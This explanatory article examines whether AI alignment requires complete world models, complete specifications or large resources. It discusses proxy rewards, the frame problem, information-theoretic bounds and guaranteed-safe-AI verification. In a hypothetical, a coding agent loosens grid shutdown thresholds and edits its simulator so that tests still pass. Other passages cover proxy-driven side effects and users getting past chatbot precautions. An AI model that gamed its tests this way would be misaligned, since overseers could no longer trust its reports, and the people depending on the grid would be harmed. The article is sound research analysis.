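# Whether AI Alignment Requires a Complete World Model or Large Resources

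## What the question asks: world models, specifications and resources

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Researchers have long disagreed about how much knowledge and how many resources are needed before a capable system is safe to use. Some hold that designers would have to write down nearly everything people care about, or predict nearly everything the system's actions will cause, and that both tasks are hopelessly large. Others think a rough goal and a rough model of the world are enough if something limits the system, such as a cap on how hard it optimises or a person who can still intervene. The answer depends a good deal on which kinds of knowledge and resources a writer has in mind.

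### A robot, a box and a vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives the standard example. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, the robot will probably break the vase.

The robot is the *agent*, which chooses actions. Everything it acts on, including the vase, is the *environment*, and a full description of the environment at one moment is its *state*. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action from what it has observed so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the usual mathematics, slightly simplified here. When the agent takes an action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and a *reward function* r(s, a) returns a number.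 The best policy has the highest expected sum of r over the whole task. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that look for such a policy by trial and error.

Under an invented scoring rule, the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The straight route, through the vase, takes 4 seconds and earns 6 points, while the route around it takes 6 seconds and earns 4. The score doesn't include the vase, so the robot goes straight, and it would do so even if that saved only half a second.

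The designer can fine the robot 5 points for a broken vase, which reverses the comparison (1 against 4). But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list and penalise every such disruption. A fixed fine is also wrong in some situations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) points out that breaking a vase is acceptable when somebody's life is at stake, and concludes that an agent has to understand the value of everything around it relative to its objective, which is a very demanding requirement.

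A *specification* defines what counts as success or what is forbidden. It can be a reward function, rules, examples or a formal property. A *partial specification* deliberately leaves some of what people value unstated. The designer of the box robot left the vase out by accident, which created a *proxy reward*, a reward that the system optimises but that differs from the true reward the designer cares about. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test environments, includes one with the same structure. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal square, and the reward for reaching the goal doesn't depend on where the box ends up. The agent can take a short path that pushes the box down into a spot it can't be moved back from, or a longer path that pushes the box to the right, which is reversible.

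### Whose knowledge has to be complete

A *world model* is a representation that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. A *complete* world model would predict every consequence relevant to the goal. As the arithmetic above shows, the robot breaks the vase because its reward does not count the vase. With a flawless model, the robot would predict the fall correctly, but the fall would still not affect its score. Improving the model may even help the robot find faster routes that break more vases. A robot whose reward does count the vase may still hit it if its model misjudges the width of the box. Amodei and colleagues distinguish a wrong objective from a right objective pursued on poor data or with too crude a model. They add a case in between, where the designer can evaluate the objective (by asking a person, for instance) but cannot do so often.

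A demand for "complete knowledge" can apply to the system's own world model, to the model its designers or a verifier use to check the system, or to the statement of what people value.

Hardly anyone asks for the system's own world model to be literally complete. Zhu compares world models to models of the atmosphere, which capture what matters for the forecast and leave out the rest. Zhu also notes that a policy may contain a model only implicitly, with no separate component that makes predictions. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, since errors can also enter through observation, memory, evaluation or the execution of an action.

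The verifier's world model is separate from the AI system it is used to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system satisfies the specification in that model. The paper says the model need not be "complete", because the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where people will use the system. To check that a robot arm never touches a vase, for example, the model must include the positions of objects and the arm's reach, but it can omit the owner's tastes. The robot may plan with a quite different model, although *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes merging the two, so that agents would learn models that both predict well and can be formally analyzed.

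A statement of what people value is different from a prediction about the world. Predicting that the vase will fall doesn't establish that its owner would mind, or that she would mind this more than a late box. But a good enough world model includes people, and so it includes what the owner would say if asked. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether that knowledge can replace a written specification.

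### What alignment might use up

The resources also differ in kind. One is information about preferences, which researchers count in bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose the room holds thirty objects that the robot could disturb. If each of the owner's objections is independent of the others, thirty answers settle which objects to leave alone. If the objections depend on combinations (moving the vase is fine, but only if the shelf under it moves too), judging each possible end state separately takes 2³⁰ answers, a little over a billion. Real preferences presumably lie somewhere in between, and where they lie greatly affects how much information the robot needs.

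Computation is a separate resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a hypothetical robot that knows almost as many facts as a human and re-examines all of them every time it moves. That strategy starts to look intractable. Verifying a system also takes computation, sometimes a great deal.

Human judgement can be scarce even when computation is plentiful. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object on the floor.

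The last resource is money or capability. The *alignment tax* is the usual name for the extra money or lost capability that comes with an aligned system compared with an unaligned one, including the expense of extra training. Two extra seconds per box is a small alignment tax. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot that may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it, and notes that when a task can't be done without a side effect, someone has to weigh completing the task against avoiding the side effect.

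A system can often need less of one resource if it uses more of another. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, uses human judgement in place of a written specification. People look at two outputs from the system and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score outputs in a way that makes those choices as likely as possible. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the learned score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original system to earn higher scores. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column from 2022, describes how people taught a robot to do backflips by watching short clips of its attempts and picking the one that looked best. Nobody had to define a backflip. Nobody would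 have to write a rule about the vase either, because people would mark down the clips in which it breaks. The method still requires human judgement and carries the risk that comes with any proxy reward. The system has to generalise from a finite number of comparisons to rooms that no clip showed.

### Intentions, outcomes and guarantees

The answer also depends on what "aligned" means. In a narrow usage, a system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it makes mistakes. If a robot tries to leave a room in the state its owner wants but breaks a vase hidden behind a curtain, its world model has a gap. Filling that gap would make the robot more useful but no more aligned. In a broader usage, alignment depends on the outcome, so the broken vase is a failure whatever the robot was trying to do. Alignment in this sense requires a much better world model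 because, as *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues, judging alignment by its consequences takes an accurate model of the setting.

The narrow usage still leaves a knowledge problem. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes following instructions from acting on the intentions behind them, and notes a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that nobody wants extreme literalness. But to work out what a person meant, a system may need a robust understanding of that person's preferences and values. It also has to make sensible choices in situations for which the person never formed an intention, and a clearly expressed intention can still be a bad one. Much of the knowledge required is then about the operator rather than the world, and it may or may not be easier to acquire.

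The other choice is between good average behaviour and a guarantee. A developer can estimate average behaviour by running the robot many times in rooms like those it will work in, with no explicit world model and no list of everything people value. But a fleet that makes ten million deliveries a day and fails once in a million still breaks about ten vases daily, which the owners can accept only if the failures do no worse damage. Großmann points out more generally that rare failures accumulate with use and can spread when systems copy themselves or interact.

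In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an assurance that holds in the limit. All three are relative to a world model and a specification, so somebody must supply both, and an error in either undermines the result. Whether alignment requires a complete world model or large resources therefore depends on what the system is required to do and how strong the assurance must be. An ordinary model and a moderate supply of human feedback might be enough for a system that usually acts on its operator's intentions. Proving that a robot arm never enters a marked zone requires a careful model of one room, but almost no information about human values. Proving that everything a system brings about will be good seems to require complete knowledge of the world and of what people value.

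### Where the question comes from

The worries about purposes and about models are both older than modern machine learning. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, retold folk tales in which magic grants wishes literally. He added a commercial version in which an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener advised being sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Großmann quotes this warning but omits its condition, which is that the machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to intervene before it is over. Where people can intervene, a flawed purpose is a smaller problem. Wiener also saw that machines could be competent without complete knowledge. The checkers programs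 of the day had no full theory of the game, but after 10 to 20 hours of play and training they beat the people who programmed them.

Nine years later, in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) ran into what they called the *frame problem*. They wanted a program to reason about its actions in formal logic, and found that they had to state both what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two rules, one for how painting changes an object's colour and another for how moving changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the program cannot conclude from those rules alone that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving changes colour. With n actions and m changeable properties, the programmer may need mn extra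 statements, which is a thousand for ten actions and a hundred properties. McCarthy and Hayes met a related difficulty with exceptions. A person who dials a number will normally reach the other party, but not if the directory has a torn page or the phone system is out of order, and the list of possible exceptions is open-ended.

Logicians more or less solved the technical problem with a default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. The wider philosophical puzzle, how a reasoner picks out what is relevant without first considering everything irrelevant, remains open. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) extends the idea to rewards, which tend to specify what to do and omit what not to do.

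The parallel suggests a similar shortcut for values, which is to assume that people want things left as they are unless they say otherwise. This is a good idea, but weaker than the original. The logical default rests on the observation that most actions leave most things unchanged. The default about values also needs the claim that the present state already suits people fairly well, so that a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Amodei and colleagues make that claim, which is plausible in a tidy office but much less so in one that is on fire. Both defaults also depend on how one describes the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on, so under that description switching the fridge on or off changes every particle in the universe. Amodei and colleagues meet the same difficulty with a spinning fan, which is unchanging under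 one description and constantly changing under another.

### The four positions

On the most demanding view, if a goal scores results regardless of the actions that produced them, designers must specify it almost completely before a powerful system can safely pursue it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions a fixed objective of this kind leads to catastrophe at high capability. They also think human preferences are too complex to codify, so they would constrain the system's capability. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI focus instead on the verifier's world model, which can be *conservative* rather than complete. A conservative model allows for every behaviour the real system might show, and some it will not, so whatever they prove safe in the model is safe in reality. Other researchers accept a partial goal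 and limit how hard the system optimises it or how much else it may disturb. Still others deliberately leave the goal open, keep the system uncertain about it, and let people fill in the rest over time. These camps disagree about whether a capable system already knows what the specification leaves out, whether it can act safely on a world model that it has reason to think incomplete, and how much computation, human judgement and money alignment takes, in theory and in practice.

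## The case that a goal judged by outcomes must be specified almost completely

The most demanding position starts from how people make requests. They leave most of what they want unsaid, and a listener with similar tastes fills in the rest. If a system scores only the stated result, nothing makes it account for what was left unsaid. Since about 2020, several researchers have tried to prove theorems that formalize this worry.

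### Complex and fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, made the informal case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The essay opens with a detailed wish for a long life, which asks for healing three standard deviations faster than average and protection from any illness that would disable the wisher for more than ten days in a row or fifteen in a year. Yudkowsky thinks adding such detail is futile because there are only three kinds of genie. A person can safely say to the first kind, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for". No wish is safe with the second kind, and the third is too weak or stupid to matter.

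His main example is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It has no mind and doesn't understand English. A user whose mother is inside a burning building shows the machine her photograph and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. An explosion that throws her body into the street would satisfy that setting. The user could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, so the user would have to add another condition, and then others.

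In a note he later added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says the essay concerns the *algorithmic complexity* of human values, which is the length of the shortest program that would describe them. The essay is therefore about how much a system's goal has to contain, not what the system can understand. He rejects some readers' view that it predicted clever machines would misunderstand people. His encyclopedia entry *Complexity of value* limits the claim to an AI that has to be complete when its makers finish it, with no further look at humans and no advice from them. A separate page, LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, explains why greater intelligence wouldn't give a system human values. Values can vary freely however intelligent a system is, so a system with a random goal is very unlikely to share values that take a long program to describe.

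Complexity alone wouldn't make a rough specification dangerous. A digital photograph contains millions of numbers, and many of them can be slightly off without spoiling the picture. In a later essay, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that human values are also complex but tolerate errors as poorly as a telephone number, where one wrong digit reaches a stranger. For example, a system that had every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever. He grants that some omissions would do limited damage, and claims only that there is more than one value whose omission alone would ruin nearly everything.

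These essays offer examples but no measurements. Fragility also seems to depend on how much power the optimiser has. People disagree about how much novelty is worth, and they live together tolerably well because none of them can remake the future to suit themselves. If small differences in values are ruinous under extreme optimisation, they should also be ruinous when a human has unlimited power. The argument must also explain why an optimiser would push the omitted values to an extreme rather than leave them alone.

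### Why the omitted values go down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give such a reason: the things people value compete for the same resources. Their model describes a state of the world, s, by L attributes, and the human's utility U(s) rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute, limits how much of everything can exist at once. The human gives a robot a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that proxy for as long as it can.

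When the robot settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed share of the common resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does include. The proxy would rise, so the state wouldn't have been final. The robot doesn't need to be hostile to the omitted attributes for this to happen, because lowering them frees resources without lowering the proxy.

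The paper's example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. In an invented case, the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 respectively, and none can fall below zero. Utility starts at 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are 7.07 each and the other two are zero. From this starting point, a proxy made of any other two attributes would also end at 14.1.

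A fall from 16 to 14.1 is small, and the theorem about unlimited losses needs two more conditions. First, for any given level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction has to make it either impossible or bad. Compactness fails if attributes can be traded one for one without limit. For example, if utility is x + y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 10, a robot can raise x by a million and lower y by a million without making anyone worse off. Compactness holds, under some further technical conditions, when the utility gained per unit of the budget shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, so that each extra click is worth less and less compared with the well-being given up for it. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause a disaster before it reaches its minimum.

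Under both conditions, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any chosen level, provided the floor is low enough for that level. Compactness is also necessary. Where it fails, they construct a proxy that the robot can optimise as far as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The result sets a severe standard for completeness, since it holds even when the goal leaves out only one attribute in a thousand. It is less informative about how much detail a goal needs, because a proxy in this model either mentions an attribute or ignores it altogether. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that all attributes share a single budget. A recommender plausibly does take up people's attention at the expense of their well-being, but many other things people value barely compete with clicks. Even within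 the model, the robot provably does good if it holds the omitted attributes constant or, under further assumptions, if the human keeps revising the proxy.

A goal learned from data will probably give many values the wrong weight instead of omitting them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small error of this kind can also have severe effects. In its main example, the terminal goal, which the designers want for its own sake, gives a large reward M, but an agent that goes for it then spends a very long time in a common state. If the proxy gives even a small reward for the instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, the agent can average M/20 by staying there. This is more than it would average by trying for the terminal goal, so an agent that maximises average proxy reward stays at the instrumental goal.

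### Counting the bits

None of this says how much information designers would have to provide. Marklund and colleagues try to put a number on it.

In their model, an environment gives the probability of each outcome under each policy. The true reward r* assigns every outcome a number between −1 and 1, and designers convey what they can of it in a proxy r̂. The system knows the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They measure the proxy's content by the number of bits it carries about r*, which is the mutual information I(r*; r̂). If the designers send their preferences in a message of fixed length, the message must have at least that many bits, whether it consists of code, written principles or a set of human choices.

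The paper then defines two baselines. *Contemporary value*, V₀, is the best expected true reward available to a policy chosen with no information about the environment or about what people want. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. *Primordial value*, V̄, is the best expected true reward when a system that knows the environment perfectly maximises a reward function containing no information about what people want. If a superintelligent robot, for instance, maximised the score that a random neural network gives to its camera images, the resulting world might look nothing like the present one. The standard deviation of the true reward in such cases is σ̄.

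Marklund and colleagues consider situations where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is well above them. They give examples to motivate this gap but don't derive it. In one, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software. Contemporary value is the value of running the grid as people run it now, and an agent acting at random would struggle to get a single code change accepted. A very capable agent, rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests, might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. It might then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid heading for a major blackout. Designers could patch this failure after seeing it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀.

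The last ingredient is *attainability*. For a given environment, the attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy can bring it about. Expected attainability is the average of this over the environments that might turn out to be the real one. Theorem 1 then says that if a system maximising the proxy performs at or above V†,

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / highest expected attainability) × KL(Bern(V†) || Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2)).

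Bern(p) stands for a coin that lands heads with probability p. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For Bern(p) and Bern(q), it equals p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits.

A simplified case from the paper shows where the product comes from. Suppose every outcome carries one of a million labels, assigned at random, and the system can attain only the outcomes with one particular label. The system will discover which label that is, but the designers don't know it when they write the goal. Their proxy therefore has to rank a good outcome highest in each of the million groups. Rewards in one group carry no information about rewards in another, so the designers have to pick out a good outcome a million separate times. The paper compares the result to a contingency plan. The KL factor reflects how much it takes to specify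 one entry in the plan, and the attainability factor reflects how many entries the plan needs.

### What the bound comes to

Take V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and a highest expected attainability of one in a million. If every outcome is either good (a reward of 1) or worthless (0), the value 0.01 corresponds to about one good outcome in 2,700. The KL factor is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits,

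and multiplying by a million gives 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. If the message length may vary with what the designers want, the bound on the average length is only about 23 bits lower. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so designers who relied entirely on such choices would need at least 2.3 million of them, assuming that the selection of the pairs gives nothing away. That would be a big labelling project, though hardly an impossible one. Since this is a lower bound, the real requirement could be much higher.

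Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger figure for their coding agent. Each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, and they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the plan needs perhaps millions or billions of entries, or millions or billions of terabytes in total.

But the length of an outcome's description isn't what the KL factor measures. By the authors' own account it scales with the number of bits needed to identify *a* safe outcome, and that depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one record in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick one out, however many terabytes each record fills. With V† held at 0.5, the theorem gives these lower bounds:

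| V̄ + σ̄/2 | KL factor | Attainability of one in a thousand | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 0.3 kilobytes | 0.3 megabytes | 0.3 gigabytes |
| one in a billion | 14 bits | 1.7 kilobytes | 1.7 megabytes | 1.7 gigabytes |
| 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion | 1 terabyte | a thousand terabytes | a million terabytes | a billion terabytes |

V̄ + σ̄/2 is ten million times smaller in the second row than in the first, but the bound is only six times as large. The bound reaches a terabyte per entry only if safe outcomes are at least as rare as 16 trillion heads in a row from a fair coin.

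Such numbers are somewhat plausible. Nearly every possible terabyte of data is noise, and a record of a well-run energy grid isn't, so safe records may be that scarce among all conceivable ones. But noise is a threat only if the system can produce it. A system that could fill its own logs with any data could attain almost any record, so its attainability would be close to one and the multiplier of millions or billions would disappear. It's hard to see how both factors could be as large as the paper suggests in the same situation, and the paper doesn't estimate either of them from data.

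### Testing the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Under this assumption, a person who said she disliked a blackout on Monday would have conveyed nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption in a rather extreme way. It divides the outcomes into cells, with the same reward throughout a cell and independent rewards in different cells, so learning the reward for one outcome gives the reward for every outcome in its cell. The bound has the same form, with the attainability of cells replacing the attainability of single outcomes.

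How much this helps depends on how attainability varies within a cell. For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues assume that the environment is deterministic and that all outcomes in a cell are equally attainable, so in a given environment the agent can attain either all of them or none. This makes a cell no easier to attain than any one of its outcomes, and the multiplier stays in the millions or billions. They conclude that generalisation is unlikely to solve the designers' problem.

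If each outcome is instead attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others, a cell of a thousand outcomes contains an attainable one about once in a thousand environments. The bound from the worked example then falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. A cell of a billion outcomes almost certainly contains an attainable one, and the bound falls to 2.3 bits. The coding agent looks closer to this case. Two records of a well-run grid may differ only in how an engineer worded a request, and people would value them equally. But in any one environment the engineer words the request in one way, so one record is attainable there and the other is not. The cell is therefore much easier to attain than either record.

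The theorem also uses the *highest* attainability of any cell, so a single cell that the system can reach almost anywhere, such as "the agent changes nothing and people run the grid as before", is enough to shrink the multiplier to about one. A few bits may still not be enough to specify a safe goal, because a weak lower bound doesn't show how much information is needed. People's judgements might also generalise badly to the outcomes a strong optimiser finds. For example, a record with slightly looser shutdown thresholds resembles a good record in almost every respect. The case that a goal needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore depends on how far human judgements carry over from familiar outcomes to the strange ones a capable system could produce, an empirical question that the theorems leave open.

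A further condition is that the range of things the system could bring about reveals nothing about what people want. The proxy can also depend on the environment only through the true reward. These conditions exclude a system that studies the people around it and revises its goal. The paper lists continued learning of preferences as a possible remedy, so it doesn't present the result as applying to systems that learn this way.

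The theorem also depends on exact maximisation. It assumes a system that knows the true environment and picks the best policy for the proxy, so it does not cover a system with an incomplete model that stops at a good enough policy. The paper proves separately that a suitably constrained system can do better than contemporary value with very little information.

Finally, the reward must not depend on the agent's actions. In the grid example, a designer might instead forbid the agent to edit the simulator, however good the consequences. Training a system to imitate human engineers also judges actions directly. The authors set such objectives aside because they hope superintelligent systems will do things no human knows how to do, such as curing cancer, and a designer can reward a cure without knowing how to produce one. The distinction is blurry in practice, because a log of the agent's commands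 is itself part of the outcome. A penalty on logged edits would therefore be an outcome-based reward, and the theorem would cover it if its other assumptions held.

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial development produces. They also point out that companies often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen, and that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective while in use. They leave to future work the question of whether it behaves as if it were. The theorem therefore supports a warning about objectives and extreme optimisers more firmly than it supports a claim about any deployed system.

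### Specifications that stop changing

In the theorems above, as in Yudkowsky's definition of complexity, the designers finish specifying the goal before the system starts work. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) centres a philosophical argument on this feature. It combines the claims that facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, and that a capable system changes the world in ways that alter what the words in its specification mean. Spizzirri illustrates the last claim with consent. Designers train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before it takes important actions. Years later, users approve almost anything because they have grown attached to the assistant, so their approval no longer shows that they chose freely.

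Spizzirri limits the conclusion to specifications that no longer change in response to what they govern, and accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded, externally monitored tool. Within those limits, the consent example is persuasive. But Spizzirri doesn't estimate how much specification would be enough, and is too pessimistic about retraining. Spizzirri says new preference data won't help because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary, but people who had lived with manipulative assistants would presumably have found words for the problem.

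### Judging consequences takes a world model too

The theorem of Marklund and colleagues concerns a system with a perfect world model and a deficient goal. Großmann's point about needing an accurate world model applies to the reverse case, in which people have stated their intentions precisely.

His example is an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction for a therapy. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows. But a pathogen that relies on a closely related binding interaction may emerge later, or may already exist unnoticed in the wild. The same capability could then be used for harm as well as for medicine, and under a cautious definition of alignment the system perhaps shouldn't have helped. Whether it was aligned depends on facts that nobody knows yet, and possibly on facts that don't exist yet.

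If alignment means that nothing bad ever follows from what a system does, this argument is hard to reject, and it applies equally to human chemists. More data and computation wouldn't be enough to meet that requirement, because they might reveal the unnoticed pathogen but can't reliably predict one that has yet to evolve.

Großmann himself replies that an action should be judged by what was knowable beforehand. He points out that negligence law assesses conduct on the information available at the time, and that a bad result alone doesn't show negligence. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned in retrospect under a test based on eventual consequences, even though it had done what people reasonably wanted. He concludes that evaluators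 should fix the intentions or other targets in advance.

By the *ex ante* standard, the protein work was acceptable, and the system's world model only had to be as good as the evidence allowed. This requires far less than a complete model, but it is not trivial, because somebody has to decide how hard the company should have looked for related pathogens before it started. That decision should depend on how bad a misuse could be. The standard also settles who is to blame, but it does not prevent the outbreak. A developer who needs assurance against the harm itself has to allow for undiscovered pathogens, and so needs a world model that represents its own gaps.

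## The case for a world model that is conservative rather than complete

A world model can allow for what its makers don't know. An engineer who can't say how hard the wind will blow can still design a bridge for every wind up to a stated speed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen co-authors, applies the same idea to AI systems. It argues that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers can miss failures, and the situations a system meets in use drift away from those it met in tests. Users got round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months. The paper calls for a guarantee instead, and a guarantee about harm in the world requires a model of what the system's outputs lead to.

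### A reservoir with an uncertain inflow

A hypothetical reservoir shows why that model needn't be exact. It overflows above 100 units of water. Each morning an AI controller sets the day's release, at most 10 units, before anyone knows the day's inflow from the river. The engineers know that the inflow is between 2 and 8 units a day, but not how likely each amount is.

Their world model is a single equation. If the morning's storage is s, the release u and the inflow w, the next morning's storage is s + w − u, where w can be anything from 2 to 8. The safety specification is that storage never exceeds 100. Suppose the controller releases at least s − 92 units whenever s is above 92. Then the next morning's storage is at most s + 8 − (s − 92) = 100. If s is 92 or less, even the largest inflow can't take it past 100. So if storage starts at or below 100, it stays there as long as the range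 for w is right, and proving this doesn't require a weather forecast.

The controller stores less water as a result. If the inflow is 5 units every day and the controller keeps as much as the rule allows, storage settles at 97. With a perfect forecast it could keep 100, so not knowing the inflow reduces the drought reserve by three units. A model that always predicted 5 units might be right on average and would also let the controller keep 100, but the first day of heavier inflow would flood the valley.

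A wider range makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to meet. Suppose a town upstream sometimes discharges up to 2 extra units, and nobody can predict when. The engineers can raise the top of the range to 10 without modelling the town's decisions, and storage then settles at 95 if the inflow is still 5. If they raise the top to 20, no rule passes, because the gate can release only 10 units a day and a run of the worst days would make even an empty reservoir overflow by the eleventh day.

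If the range is too narrow, a policy can be proven safe in the model and still fail in the valley. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong on any given step with probability at most ε, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 per day, this lower bound is 96% over a year but only 69% over ten years. To raise it to 99% over ten years, the engineers need an error rate of about one day in 360,000, or one day in roughly a thousand years. Nobody has river records that long, so the engineers would have to justify the range partly by understanding where the water comes from.

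### How the three parts fit together

In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. Each distribution describes risk with known odds, and the set as a whole represents Knightian uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds. A safety specification gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 relative to the model, and a verifier calculates or bounds that score. The model must cover every effect that matters to the specification, conservatively where feasible. The same method can handle people, whom nobody can model both accurately and intelligibly. The model lists a class of things each person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe whichever of them occurs.

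Dalrymple and his co-authors insist that a system must be able to satisfy the specification completely. This matters because the theorems of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concern a proxy that a robot keeps increasing for as long as it can, whereas the controller gains nothing by making the reservoir safer once it is safe. But the controller usually has another objective as well, and the specification protects only what it covers. If the controller earns money from electricity, it may release 10 units whenever prices are high and wash out a campsite downstream.

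The engineers can cap the release at 7 units a day, but they lose the permanent guarantee, because the reservoir then gains a unit on each of the worst days. They can still prove that a reservoir starting at 60 won't overflow for 40 days at that rate, and repeat the check before the 40 days are up. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests limiting guarantees to fixed periods like this. It also suggests watching for signs that the model is wrong, such as an inflow of 9, and keeping a trustworthy backup, since some controllers, such as a moving car's, can't be safely switched off.

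Any of the three parts can be weak or strong. The paper grades each one by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None, with assumptions implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | None, because the specification covers every possible world |
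| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: a tool that adapts its test inputs to make the system fail | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The most demanding position calls for a nearly complete specification, which is at the top of the specification scale, while the reservoir's rule is only at Level 3. Verifiers, however, give strong guarantees only at Levels 8 to 10. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling its sensors rigorously and its social surroundings loosely.

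Engineers already write adequate world models for aircraft controllers by hand. AI systems would probably have to write much of the model for an economy or ecosystem, as readable programs that experts would review. AI systems could also search for the proofs. That search may take a lot of computation, and Young claims in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are computationally intractable in general. But a few hundred lines of code can check a finished proof, so people don't have to trust the system that found it.

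### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple had published a more ambitious plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, in December 2022 under his online name, davidad. He proposed using AI to end the "acute risk period", in which somebody might build a catastrophic system, without waiting for researchers to learn how to give an AI good values. The plan's title echoes Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which recommends delegating parts of a large task to AI systems under human guidance instead of relying on one opaque agent. In davidad's version, some AI services help people write a world model, others help them state what they want, and others search for policies that score well on both. A review process then determines whether to deploy the result.

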